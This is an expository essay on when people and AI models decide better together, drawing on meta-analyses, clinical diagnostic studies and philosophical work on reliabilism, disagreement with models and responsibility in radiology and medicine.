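The 2024 average combines opposite results. When people alone did better than the model alone, the pair outperformed both (*g* = 0.46), but when the model alone did better, the pair did worse than the model (*g* = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and co-authors, who used the same interface, the same pool of participants and equally accurate models for different tasks. Two of the tasks came out in opposite ways:

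| Share of correct answers | Person alone | Model alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest this is because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the model is wrong. This skill mattered a great deal because a person made the final decision after seeing the model's output in more than 95% of the systems they studied. For example, someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for overruling a model that usually can.

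The 2026 results are less encouraging about cases where the person is stronger than the model. In these cases, assisted people achieve complementarity if they outperform unaided people. In the newer experiments, assisted people outperformed unaided people by a wide margin when the model was stronger, but not when the person was. The clear gain found in 2024 therefore comes mainly from older systems and may not carry over to generative AI.

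The 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues also found that results varied with the kind of task. When people chose from a fixed set of options, the person and model together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). When people created something, such as a text or an image, the pair did better (*g* = 0.19), but with only 34 effect sizes this result could easily have arisen by chance. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work mixes inventive parts with routine ones that a model can take over. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the model each worked out a complete answer, and the person then chose between them. Reading a head scan for bleeding usually follows the same procedure.

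### Clinicians compared with the model alone

Clinical studies that record results for unassisted clinicians, assisted clinicians and the model alone on the same cases allow a more direct comparison. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, reanalysed two such studies, one on chest X-rays and one on melanoma, a skin cancer. They covered six settings and 8,723 reads, where a read is one clinician's judgement of one case. In every setting, assisted clinicians scored higher than unassisted ones and lower than the model alone.

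Each read scored 1 − (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability of disease and *y* is 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not. A clinician who says 80% scores 0.96 if the disease is present and 0.36 if it is absent. The model's lead over unassisted clinicians equals the assisted clinicians' gain plus their remaining shortfall, so comparing the gain with that total shows how much of the lead they closed. A and B are two designs of the chest X-ray study.

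| Khosravi and Huo | Reads | Gain over clinician alone | Shortfall against model alone | Share of the model's lead gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray A, no patient history | 1,980 | 0.0056 | 0.0175 | 24% |
| Chest X-ray A, with history | 1,977 | 0.0024 | 0.0143 | 14% |
| Chest X-ray B, no history | 875 | 0.0185 | 0.0246 | 43% |
| Chest X-ray B, with history | 875 | 0.0106 | 0.0157 | 40% |
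| Melanoma, model's support | 1,508 | 0.0836 | 0.0206 | 80% |
| Melanoma, support with explanations | 1,508 | 0.0713 | 0.0328 | 68% |

The dermatology readers gained most of the model's potential benefit, while the chest X-ray readers missed most of it. The shortfalls are about two to three times their standard errors, so the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. The gains over unassisted clinicians are less certain in the two settings where readers had the patient's history. The six settings come from two studies, which makes them much weaker evidence than six separate studies would be. Some clinicians also judged the same case more than once, so an earlier look may have influenced a later one.

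The gap was wider in a study of rare diseases. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RareLens*, built a system that combines the reasoning of several language models and tested it on 1,287 past cases, 371 of them rare diseases. Twenty-three physicians from ten hospitals took part. A case counted as a success only if screening, diagnosis, treatment and prognosis were all correct. The system alone succeeded in 21.3% of the rare cases, physicians with its help in 10.0%, and unaided physicians in 0.8%.

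Requiring success at every stage magnifies differences in accuracy. Someone who is right 90% of the time at each of four independent stages gets all four right 66% of the time, compared with 41% for someone who is right 80% of the time at each. But the physicians were already well behind the system at the first stage, where it recognised 78% of the rare cases as possible rare diseases, compared with 57% for assisted physicians and 37% for unaided physicians.

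The system's help did the physicians little harm. At screening, it turned 49.8% of their wrong answers into right ones and only 7.3% of their right answers into wrong ones. The larger problem was that half of their wrong answers stayed wrong, although the system must have been wrong about some of those cases too. The physicians had committed to an assessment before they saw the system's output, which may have anchored them to their first answer. Chen and colleagues did not measure the cause, and they note that other ways of working, such as having the model gather and organise the information first, could produce different results.

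In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), Microsoft AI announced a study comparing its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with physicians. The system started from a patient's initial complaint, then asked questions and ordered tests one at a time. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*, it was right in 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians with reference materials were right in 36.1%. On 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%. The study did not test physicians who were using the system, so it doesn't show whether a doctor's involvement would improve or worsen the system's diagnoses.

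### The objection that the person subtracts value

If the pair's performance regularly falls between the person's and the model's, then including the person makes decisions worse wherever the model is stronger. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) come close to this view in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, concluding that on decisions with checkable answers, adding a person to a stronger model has repeatedly lowered performance, except where the collaboration was deliberately designed. In one trial they cite, physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning and physicians without it had 74%, while the model alone scored 92%.

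A system that is far more accurate than physicians is hard for them to improve on. Microsoft's system was wrong in about 20% of the emergency cases, so a physician who overruled it in randomly chosen cases would be right at most about one time in five, even if they gave the correct diagnosis whenever the system was wrong. To improve on the system, the physician would have to be right in more of the overruled cases than the system was. That might be possible, since checking a proposed diagnosis can be easier than thinking of it, but physicians' unaided scores do not show whether they can do it.

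The objection is limited even if the person has no special advantage over the model, because researchers identify the better party after seeing the results, while a hospital has to choose beforehand. A hospital would have done badly if it had let either of the two weaker products in the Stockholm head-scan study work alone. Keeping a radiologist on every scan is a reasonable precaution until the hospital has tested the model on its own patients. If the tests show that the model is clearly stronger, this precaution no longer answers the objection.

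### What the tests leave out

One objection to benchmarks is that they leave out what only a person can observe. The exchanges in Microsoft's study took place in writing, and Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* reports that the simulation could make up an answer when the patient's file did not contain one. Physicians could not notice that a patient was unusually pale or ask a relative what had happened. At a real bedside, the doctor may have useful information that never reaches the model.

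The chest X-ray settings allow a rough test of whether extra information narrows the gap between readers and the model, because some readers had the patient's clinical history and others did not. The model's lead over unassisted readers was smaller when they had the history, by 28% in design A and 39% in design B. The shortfall of the assisted readers was also smaller, but it remained, and the changes in it are well within the margin of error.

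The argument that people have information the model lacks is strongest when the decisive facts are hard to write down, and weaker when someone could simply type them in. Even private knowledge improves a joint decision only if its benefit outweighs the harm from mistakes people make in combining it with the model's output. Microsoft plans a study in which patients at a Boston hospital will interact directly with the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with those of independent physicians. The study will capture some information missing from the files, but it will again compare the system with physicians rather than test how well they decide together.

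Another reply is that the scored answer may be a poor stand-in for the real goal, for instance because it is wrong. When clinicians reviewed 71 of the emergency records from which Microsoft drew its cases, they corrected 13 of the reference diagnoses, or 18%. If the same share of the scored diagnoses was wrong, the errors could distort the gap between the system and the physicians by up to 37 percentage points, because a mislabelled case can both credit the system for a wrong diagnosis and mark the physician down for a right one. The system's lead was 33.5 points. But to explain the whole lead, both errors would have had to occur in more than nine out of ten mislabelled cases, and the physicians were right less than half the time overall. Bad labels make the size of the lead uncertain, but they are very unlikely to account for all of it.

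Accuracy can also miss what matters most in a decision. A correct diagnosis does not guarantee safe treatment, and counting errors gives the same weight to a harmless slip and a fatal one. Vaccaro and colleagues argued in 2024 that it may be worth keeping people involved in radiology and bail decisions, even when the model is more accurate on average, if they prevent rare but very harmful mistakes.

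A study that counts only errors can make a human reviewer look harmful even when the reviewer helps patients. In the head-scan study, the best model in Stockholm missed 17 bleeds and raised 39 false alarms. Suppose a radiologist who checked its work found 8 of the missed bleeds but added 60 false alarms. Total errors would rise from 56 to 108. But if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, total harm would fall from 362 units (17 × 19 + 39) to 270 (9 × 19 + 99).

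This is a good argument for scoring decisions by the harm they do, but the pooled averages can't show whether people actually prevent the worst errors. A hospital can also lower a model's cutoff so that it misses fewer bleeds but raises more false alarms. The fair comparison is therefore between the radiologist and a model already adjusted in this way.

### Dividing the work

Most of the poor results come from experiments in which the person sees the model's answer and then decides. In the 2026 analysis, experiments in which people and models handled different parts of a task showed larger gains over the person alone, and their results also compared better with whichever of the two did better alone. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues had found only three experiments with a division of labour fixed in advance. The average *g* across those three was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, which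 is too wide to support any conclusion.

Vaccaro and colleagues call the newer finding exploratory. They tested many features of the experiments without adjusting for the number of tests, which makes a chance finding more likely. Researchers who divide a task may also choose tasks that are easy to divide, or design the whole collaboration more carefully. Only experiments that give the same task to teams that divide it and teams that don't could separate these explanations.

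Dividing the work also means that people no longer judge every case. A radiology department might let the model clear the scans it is most confident about and have radiologists read the rest. If the model is more reliable on the first group and the radiologists on the second, the department could do better than either working alone. But no radiologist would have checked the cleared scans for bleeding. This argument therefore supports combining people and models across a service but not in every decision, so the objection is partly right.

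A formula can also combine the two judgements after the person and the model have made them separately. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, regard complementarity as well documented for independent judgements that researchers combine statistically. This fits the older results from business forecasting and suggests that people often have knowledge worth adding, but that much of it is lost when they have to weigh the model's answer themselves.

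### Learning from results

Berger and colleagues re-examined all 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and blame part of the disappointing record on how researchers run their experiments. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback on whether answers were right, so participants had little chance to learn where the model was reliable. Only 10 of the 74 papers included any condition with such feedback.

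Where participants received feedback, the average *g* against the better party was 0.12. Where they did not, it was −0.17. Neither figure was clearly different from zero, and the evidence for a difference between them was tentative. The contrast was sharper when the model also explained its answers:

| Berger and colleagues, experiments with explanations | Effect sizes | *g* against the better party | 95% credible interval |
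|---|---|---|---|
| With outcome feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Without outcome feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Explanations may make an answer more persuasive whether or not the answer is right, and people may need to see outcomes before they can tell good explanations from bad ones. This could also be part of the reason the 2024 analysis found no overall benefit from explanations.

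None of the studies varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so these are correlations between different experiments. The positive result for explanations with feedback rests on 24 effect sizes, and its interval includes zero. In three studies with records of individual answers, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to follow a better-performing model more closely when they had informative signals. That would make assisted people more accurate, but they will only match the model unless they also learn when it is wrong.

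Feedback is easier to give in a laboratory than in a hospital. Berger and colleagues note that feedback teaches little when it is late or unreliable, or when nothing visible in the case predicts the outcome. A radiologist may never hear what happened to a patient whose scan looked clear. A department could change that by sending later scans and final diagnoses to whoever made the first reading, along with the model's original answer. These studies did not test whether this would produce complementarity in radiology, but their results suggest it is worth trying.

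### Tasks that still favour the pair

Some pairs of a person and a model do better than either does alone. This happened when people classified birds in Cabrera's experiment and when endoscopists judged colorectal lesions with a commercial product. Khosravi and Huo give a more striking case from CentaurEval, a benchmark of coding tasks designed for collaboration. The AI agent alone passed 0.67% of the time, people alone 18.89%, and the two together 31.11%. The agent presumably helped because it could do parts of tasks that it could not finish by itself.

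These examples refute the claim that a person can no longer add anything. They do not show how common such tasks are, since CentaurEval's tasks were designed to reward collaboration. The results also depend on the models available at the time. Margondai and colleagues list areas where people had kept an advantage, such as unfamiliar problems and knowing the limits of one's own competence, but add that the advantage has been shrinking from one benchmark to the next. A department that found its radiologists and its model to be complementary would have to retest the radiologists alone, the model alone and the two together after each major upgrade.

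## When relying on a model is justified, and what to do when it disagrees

Test results describe past cases. A radiologist with a new scan on the screen has to decide whether those results justify relying on the model for this patient, before anyone knows the true answer. The case for relying on the person and the model together has four steps:

- The person and the model use partly different evidence and make different mistakes.
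- A process that uses both can therefore be more reliable than either alone.
- Whether someone is justified in accepting an answer depends on the reliability of the process that produced it.
- So the right thing to assess is the person and the model together, under a fixed way of working.

How much a person's mistakes differ from a model's varies by task, as Byun and Wilder's forecasts showed. Combining the two may also bring no gain in reliability, and experiments have not found one on average. The conclusion holds even without a gain, because a patient gets the answer that the radiologist reached after seeing the model's output. The reliability of that joint process matters to the patient even if the model would do better by itself, and a hospital would find out whether it does by measuring the joint process.

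### Reliable processes

The link between reliability and justification comes from reliabilism, a theory that the American philosopher Alvin Goldman developed from the late 1970s. On this view, a belief is justified when it comes from a process that usually gives correct results in the circumstances. Eyesight in good light is such a process, unlike wishful thinking. People can have justified beliefs about what they see without knowing how eyes work. Similarly, a radiologist could be justified in accepting a flag without knowing how the model produced it.

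Some philosophers think this is too generous. In 1980 Laurence BonJour imagined a man called Norman who has a reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. When the power leads Norman to believe that the president is in New York, his belief comes from a reliable process, yet he seems to have no good reason to hold it. A radiologist who follows an excellent model without asking about its record is in a similar position. The patients benefit from the model's quality, but the radiologist has merely been lucky. Someone who makes decisions for other people therefore needs both a reliable process and evidence that it is reliable.

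Reliabilism also leaves open which process counts. When a radiologist reads a scan, the process could be described as reading head scans with this product, reading them at the end of a night shift, or reading scans of patients who have had brain surgery. Each description covers a different set of past cases, and the error rate may differ between sets. Philosophers call this the generality problem. A sensible working answer, dating back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest set of cases for which there are enough records. A department with thousands of scans but only a dozen from patients with earlier surgery has good evidence about the model in general and very little about its use in that group.

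### Depending on what one cannot check

Most knowledge already depends on other people's work. In 1985 the American philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done or checked all of it alone. He argued that relying on an expert is often more rational than judging for oneself, because people who insisted on checking everything would end up with worse beliefs. A radiologist similarly depends on the physicists who designed the scanner and the researchers who tested the model. The scientists in Hardwig's example also relied on one another's honesty, but a model has no honesty to rely on, so the radiologist has to depend on the tests and the people who ran them.

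The idea of treating two contributors as a single process comes from distributed cognition, a field that studies how groups of people think with the help of tools. Its best-known example is Edwin Hutchins's 1995 study of navigation on a US Navy ship. Some sailors measured the directions of landmarks and reported them to a colleague, who drew the lines on a chart, so no sailor worked out the ship's position alone. Kirsh (1999), in *Distributed Cognition, Coordination and Environment Design*, wanted to turn such research into principles for designing better workplaces, based on how people interact with one another and with the resources and constraints around them.

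This approach highlights failures of coordination. If the sailors measure two landmarks a minute apart while the ship is moving, both measurements can be accurate and the plotted position still wrong. *AI and Ethics When Human Beings Collaborate With AI Agents* makes the same point about people and AI systems, which can each act correctly and still produce a bad result together, for instance because one ignores what the other has done. In a radiology department, a model might correctly flag a bleed, but the alert might appear in a window that nobody has open. Testing the model and the radiologist separately would not reveal that problem.

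### Three kinds of evidence that a pair is reliable

Ferrario and colleagues start from computational reliabilism, a version of Goldman's theory that covers simulations, algorithms and AI systems. It holds that a person is justified in accepting the output of a computational process for a task if and only if the process is reliable for that task. Ferrario and colleagues count a person and a model working under a fixed protocol as one such process. They conclude that a third party, such as a patient, manager or regulator, is justified in accepting the pair's answer if and only if the pair is reliable for the task.

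Nobody can observe reliability directly, so people look for signs of it, called reliability indicators. This table gives examples of the three kinds for the head-scan model.

| Kind of indicator | What it covers | Example in radiology |
|---|---|---|
| Technical performance | Accuracy, patterns of error, stability, results for different groups | How many bleeds radiologists find with the model's help, in older and younger patients |
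| Scientific fit | Whether the task, evidence, target and cutoffs meet the standards of the field | Whether the cutoff reflects how much worse a miss is than a false alarm |
| Social and institutional practice | Training, monitoring, clear roles, incident reports, control of updates | Whether radiologists hear about a software update before it changes the flags |

Complementarity should be considered alongside technical performance. If a person and a model working together have repeatedly outperformed each of them working alone, there is good evidence that either would have done worse without the other. Ferrario and colleagues give complementarity more weight when the gain is large, lasts through software updates and changes in the patients, and doesn't put an excessive burden on staff.

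They distinguish reliability from complementarity, because a pair can have one without the other. If a model never made a mistake, no pair could beat it, but a person who always followed it would be part of a perfectly reliable process. Conversely, a very inaccurate person and a very inaccurate model can do better together than either does alone and still be unreliable. A model that is unreliable alone can even be part of a reliable pair, if its weakness is well known and staff therefore check its answers carefully.

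A gain may also cost more than it is worth. Ferrario and colleagues therefore define

net gain = reduction in loss compared with the better party alone − *λ* × cost,

where *λ* is the smallest reduction in loss that an institution would accept for each unit of cost. Suppose a radiologist and a model make 10 fewer errors per 1,000 scans than the better of the two alone, and that this takes 50 extra hours of work. The pair avoids 0.2 errors per hour. A department that requires at least 0.1 would find this worthwhile, while one with a severe shortage of radiologists might require 0.5 and spend the hours elsewhere. They give the example of a forensic laboratory that compares voice recordings. The examiner and the software usually agree, so using both adds little accuracy, and each extra round of checking delays cases. The laboratory can still be highly reliable because it uses the software only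 under tested conditions and has colleagues review the work.

The account has no method for combining the indicators, so two auditors could agree on all the facts about a department, weigh them differently, and disagree about whether patients should accept its readings. Reliability also comes in degrees, but the definition needs a yes or no, so someone has to set a threshold. The protocol, task and model stay fixed, but different qualified people can take the human role. A good departmental average could hide one radiologist who regularly overrules the model when it is right. The account is most useful as a guide to what a hospital should measure and disclose. Ferrario and colleagues supply a checklist for this and advise regulators not to make complementarity a legal target, since institutions might then pursue it at the expense of everything else.

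### A good record and a particular patient

One objection is that a record of past cases gives no reasons about the patient at hand. The psychologist Gordon Allport raised it against statistical prediction in the 1940s, arguing that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. Kempt and Nagel (2021) make a related point about diagnosis in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*. They write that a track record is a general argument for trusting an expert and doesn't address a disagreement about a specific case. A doctor who follows whichever party has the better record chooses between the two opinions without resolving the disagreement.

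Allport was right that a person may have features that change the odds. But a doctor's reasoning about a patient also depends on past cases, whether from textbooks, trials or memory. A record of past cases can also be a good reason for a single choice. A patient choosing between operations with death rates of 2% and 20% will have only one operation, but should still prefer the safer one unless something about their case reverses the comparison. Allport's objection is therefore a reason to look for such facts, but not to ignore the record when there are none.

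Records can also be more specific than Kempt and Nagel suggest. A department can keep a separate count, for each type of scan, of who turned out to be right when a radiologist and the model disagreed. That record applies directly to the next disagreement. It can justify following the model, but it doesn't explain why the model gave its answer, so it gives the radiologist no medical reasons to share with the patient.

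### Inscrutable models

Another objection is that nobody can follow how a modern model reaches an answer, because it combines too many factors. A person who can't follow the reasoning may not notice when it goes wrong. Ferreira, in *Inscrutable processes*, replies that people often do well to follow guidance they don't understand. Ferreira distinguishes knowing conformity, where someone knows what justifies the guidance, from mere conformity, where they know only what to do. A child who stays away from a stove because their parents said so avoids a burn, just like a child who knows the stove is hot.

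Adults rely on mere conformity too. Patients follow medical advice that they would need years of training to assess. A court may adopt another court's conclusion without examining the reasoning behind it, partly because the judges feel they lack the expertise. Ferreira calls such arrangements a division of deliberative labour and argues that they let people achieve more than they could by working everything out alone. Developers must still answer for the choices behind an inscrutable model, such as its training data, its target and its role in the decision.

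The argument assumes that the guidance works, and Ferreira thinks one can judge that only by its results. This shows that inscrutability alone doesn't make reliance unjustified. But the child who only obeys their parents has no reason to avoid a hot pan the parents never mentioned. A radiologist who only follows flags is equally unprepared if the hospital buys a scanner whose images differ from those in the model's training data. Checking results will eventually reveal the problem, but some patients may be harmed first.

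Ferrario and colleagues respond to a similar criticism from the philosopher Ramón Alvarado, who argues that it is hard to diagnose a model's failures from outside. They treat knowledge of a model's inner workings as useful but often optional, and rely on monitoring, escalation and control of updates to catch failures. Their answer is reasonable where patients' true diagnoses arrive quickly and in large numbers, but much weaker where outcomes take years to appear or where nobody learns what happened to the people who were turned away.

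Software-generated explanations fill only part of the gap. Kempt and Nagel discuss LIME, a method that estimates which features of a case mattered most to a model's answer. They argue that such summaries leave the doctor to supply the medical reasoning, and so to interpret the output in light of their own assumptions. The experiments in which explanations without feedback were associated with worse results give this worry some support.

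### A tool or a colleague

A third objection is that calling people and models partners misdescribes their relationship. Evans, Robbins and Bryson (2023), in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?*, argue that collaborators have similar status, with comparable capacities for intentional action and moral responsibility. A model may have considerable freedom in how it reaches its ends, but people always choose those ends, and their interests may differ from those of the people who work with the model. In most workplaces, the employer will own or operate it. Sarkar (2023), in *Enough With "Human-AI Collaboration"*, adds that the word "collaboration" hides the labour of the people who make these systems possible, many of them in the Global South, and prefers to call AI a tool or an instrument.

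Much of this is right, but it doesn't undermine the case for assessing the person and the model together. The sailors' chart was part of a reliable process even though it wasn't a colleague. In *Keeping the Collectivity in Mind?*, by Collins, Clark and Shrager, the sociologist Harry Collins accepts the extended mind, the idea that tools can form part of a person's thinking, but insists that the relation between people and their tools is asymmetrical. Andy Clark, who helped to develop the idea of the extended mind, agrees that the relation is asymmetrical. A hospital can likewise measure the joint accuracy of a radiologist and a model while treating only the radiologist as someone who can make promises, care about the patient or be at fault.

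The objection also adds to the evidence users should look for. If other people chose the model's goals, users need to know what those goals are. A manufacturer that fears lawsuits over missed bleeds might set a low cutoff and leave hospitals to deal with the false alarms. The flags could be accurate by the manufacturer's standard but unsuitable for a particular department. The objection most weakens arguments that apply rules from human relationships to models, such as the rule that a doctor should give a colleague's opinion the same weight as their own.

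### What a bare disagreement shows

Philosophers have studied how people should respond when they disagree with an epistemic peer, someone with about the same evidence and ability to judge it. On the equal-weight view, which Kempt and Nagel apply to second opinions between doctors, each peer should give the other's opinion as much weight as their own, and so become less confident. They can then compare reasons to find out where they diverged.

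A model is rarely a peer in this sense. It may have different evidence and a very different error rate. A simple example shows why the error rate matters. Suppose a radiologist gives the right yes-or-no answer in 80% of cases and a model in 90%, and their errors are independent. Out of 1,000 cases, they would divide like this:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist right | 720 | 80 |
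| Radiologist wrong | 180 | 20 |

The radiologist and the model disagree in 260 of the 1,000 cases, and the model is right in 180 of those, or 69%. If no information is available beyond the two verdicts, the best policy is to follow the model every time, which gives 900 right answers. Giving both verdicts equal weight would leave the radiologist undecided in every disagreement, even though the model is more than twice as likely to be right.

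Always following the model amounts to treating it as an authority. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority's instruction pre-empts other reasons, meaning that it replaces them rather than being weighed alongside them. His main justification was that people sometimes do better by following an authority than by acting on their own judgement of the same reasons. Arnon Keren later applied the idea to belief. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) quotes his definition, on which an authority's word gives people a reason to disregard other relevant evidence they have.

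Pozzi and colleagues think that neither models nor doctors should have this kind of authority, because a model's output is usually one piece of evidence among several. They are right in principle, since a perfect reasoner who weighed all the evidence would never do worse than one who ignored some of it. Suppose that on a particular scan the radiologist has a kind of evidence that is right 97% of the time, well above their average of 80%. If the model still has a 90% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the radiologist is right in about 78% of such disagreements and should overrule the model. Under these assumptions, the radiologist is more likely to be right than the model whenever their evidence on the case is more than 90% reliable.

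In practice, the radiologist has to know when their evidence is that good. People often misjudge this, which is the best argument for pre-emption. Raz's version of pre-emption is also narrower than Keren's wording suggests. An authority's instruction replaces only the reasons the authority was supposed to consider, so a radiologist could still use evidence that the model never had.

### The broken leg

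Meehl gave the classic example of such evidence in 1954. An equation gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone sensible who learned this would drop the equation's prediction, because the fact is almost certain, has an obvious bearing on the outcome, and is too rare for the equation to include. A radiologist might have a similar reason to overrule a model that flags a bleed on a CT scan, since old calcium deposits can look like fresh blood. If a scan from three years ago shows the same bright spot in the same place, and the model uses only today's scan, the radiologist has decisive evidence that the model lacks.

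Suppose the radiologist in the example finds such evidence in 30 of the 1,000 cases, overrules the model in those, and is right in 27 of them. This corrects 27 errors and introduces 3, so the number of right answers rises from 900 to 924. Accuracy increases from 90% to 92.4%, which is higher than either the radiologist or the model achieves alone.

That leaves 230 disagreements, and the radiologist is right in 53 of them, or 23%. Suppose they also overrule the model in 70 of these, without being able to tell in which cases they are right. They will be right in about 16 and wrong in about 54, and accuracy will fall to about 88.6%.

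| Policy when the two disagree | Overrides per 1,000 cases | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the radiologist | 260 | 800 |
| Always follow the model | 0 | 900 |
| Overrule only on strong outside evidence | 30 | 924 |
| The same, plus 70 indiscriminate overrides | 100 | about 886 |

About 45 indiscriminate overrides are enough to cancel the gain from the good ones. A radiologist who overruled the model in 100 cases might remember the 27 striking catches and feel sure they had done well, even though the department would have been better off if they had never overruled the model.

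Meehl and his followers suspected that experts see "broken legs", facts that justify overruling a formula, far too often. The comparisons that Grove and Meehl collected support this suspicion, because extra information seldom helped clinicians beat the formula. Bishop and Trout, in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, propose a "golden rule of predictive modelling": in problems of social prediction, formulas are at least as reliable as human experts, and typically more reliable, when both use the same evidence. One formula predicted the auction prices of mature Bordeaux wines better than expert tasters did. The same-evidence condition suggests that a person should be much more willing to overrule a stronger model because of a fact the model didn't have than because they interpret the same facts differently.

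This rule of thumb depends on the model being more accurate than the person. The endoscopists who judged colorectal lesions were more accurate than their model, and they were usually right when they kept their own answer against it, even though they were looking at the same video clips. The result of the worked example also depends on the assumed figures of 80% and 90%. A department has to estimate those figures for its own staff and its own product before it can say whose answer to follow by default.

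Many guidelines say that a person must be able to overrule the model but, as Pozzi and colleagues point out, rarely explain when the person should. A bad override can do serious harm. Pozzi and colleagues cite a 2015 rollercoaster accident at the British theme park Alton Towers that seriously injured five people after staff overruled a computerised safety system. A hospital could ask radiologists who overrule a model to record any information they had that the model was not given. The hospital could then check whether overrides based on such information turn out right more often than the rest.

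### Asking another doctor

Kempt and Nagel propose a different way to settle disagreements when a model gives a second opinion on a doctor's diagnosis. They argue that the model can't fully replace a colleague because it neither gives medical reasons nor responds to them. A doctor who disagrees with it has to justify their decision but can't discuss the disagreement with it. Under their "rule of disagreement", another doctor must give an opinion if the model contradicts the initial diagnosis, and nothing more is required if it agrees.

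Kempt and Nagel support the rule with an analogy. A doctor asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague disagrees in writing, then dies before the two can discuss it. In Kempt and Nagel's view, the first doctor may not simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer bear responsibility for it. The analogy is persuasive about responsibility but less so about evidence. The colleague's opinion is as likely to be correct as it was before the death, so the first doctor would be foolish to ignore it.

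The rule could work well in the example. Suppose the other doctor is also right 80% of the time, makes errors independently, and has the final say on each of the 260 disagreements. That doctor would settle 208 correctly, bringing the total to 928 right answers, slightly more than under the broken-leg policy. The rule would require an extra reading in about a quarter of all cases.

This result depends heavily on the two doctors making their mistakes independently, and doctors with similar training may find the same scans difficult. If the other doctor repeated half of the radiologist's mistakes but was still right 80% of the time overall, that doctor would settle only 160 of the disagreements correctly. The total would fall to 880, which is worse than following the model. Whoever settles the disagreements has to be right in more than 69% of them to improve on the model. Two doctors who discuss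 their reasons may do better than these figures suggest, but they may also persuade each other that the model is wrong.

In *Agree to disagree*, Jongsma and Sand (2022) object that agreement needs justifying as much as disagreement does. A doctor and a model can reach the same answer for different reasons or by coincidence, and both can be wrong. They argue that consistency would therefore require another doctor's opinion in every case, which would eliminate the expected time savings. Pozzi and colleagues cite later work that calls a shared mistake "false confirmation" and warns that it can make a doctor more confident in a wrong diagnosis.

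Kempt and Nagel have a good reply if the radiologist's errors and the model's are independent. The two then agree in 740 of the 1,000 cases and are both wrong in only 20 of those, or 2.7%. An extra reading is much more likely to find a mistake among the 260 disagreements, where following the model would leave 80 errors. But suppose the overall accuracies stay the same and the model makes mistakes only on scans that the radiologist also gets wrong. The two then agree in 900 cases and are wrong in 100 of those, or 11%, while the model is right in every disagreement. All 100 of the model's errors would be in cases that nobody looked at again. When a radiologist and a model look at the same image, the overlap between their errors may well be somewhere between these extremes. A department that adopted the rule would need to recheck a random sample of agreed cases to measure it.

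The rule also requires the doctor to make a diagnosis before seeing the model's. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions* (2021), Kempt and Nagel acknowledge that doctors may be tempted to look at the model's answer first and then work backwards to a matching diagnosis, which would make the agreement worthless as a check. They suggest software that responds only after the doctor has entered a diagnosis, along with an appeal to professional ethics. However, committing to a diagnosis first could be why the physicians in the rare-disease study kept so many of their wrong answers.

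### Disagreements about more than the facts

Yes-or-no examples make it seem that every disagreement has one correct answer. Pozzi and colleagues use a more complicated case, in which an imaginary model recommends treatments. A 75-year-old patient with kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut has a small blood clot in a minor artery of the lung. Blood thinners would reduce the danger from the clot but increase the risk of bleeding, and medical guidelines don't settle which matters more. The model recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The doctor sees that the patient is stable and worried about bleeding, and prefers monitoring without drugs.

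A doctor and a model may disagree because the doctor has evidence the model lacks, because they weigh the same evidence differently, or because they agree about the risks but differ over which is worse to take. A record of past accuracy helps only with disputes about facts. A radiologist and a model could agree on the chance of a bleed and still disagree about raising the alarm, because one has a lower threshold for doing so. Someone has to weigh the harms to settle that disagreement, and in a treatment decision the patient's own view should count for a great deal.

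Pozzi and colleagues argue that a disagreement can improve a decision if the doctor treats it as a sign of real uncertainty. The doctor can look for more evidence, repeat a test, change a dose or refer the patient to a specialist. In their example, the doctor reconsiders and chooses a short course of blood thinners. They add that a second opinion may be too slow for a patient like this, and that another doctor might recommend yet another treatment.

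Their example shows that a doctor can compromise between following the model and overruling it, but it doesn't show that the compromise is better. A short course could carry some risk of bleeding and still fail to prevent another clot, so the doctor needs evidence about short courses as well as respect for both opinions.

They conclude that no standard procedure could handle every kind of disagreement. This makes it hard to assess a doctor and a model as a pair, because a reliability estimate means little if the way the two work together changes from case to case. A hospital can reduce this problem by fixing the first step and leaving the rest to judgement. Before changing or keeping an answer, the doctor would record whether the dispute is about a finding, the weight of the evidence, or the harm the patient is willing to risk. The hospital could then check the factual disputes against later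 diagnoses, and review the others by asking whether the doctor had explained the choice to the patient.

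## What it can mean to share responsibility with a model in the room

A well-justified decision can still end in a death. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, describe a "deferential radiologist" who suspects that a tumour is malignant. A model with a better record than the radiologist's classifies it as benign with high confidence. Having wrongly disagreed with the model before, the radiologist follows it and doesn't recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant and the patient dies. Without the model, the radiologist would have acted on the suspicion.

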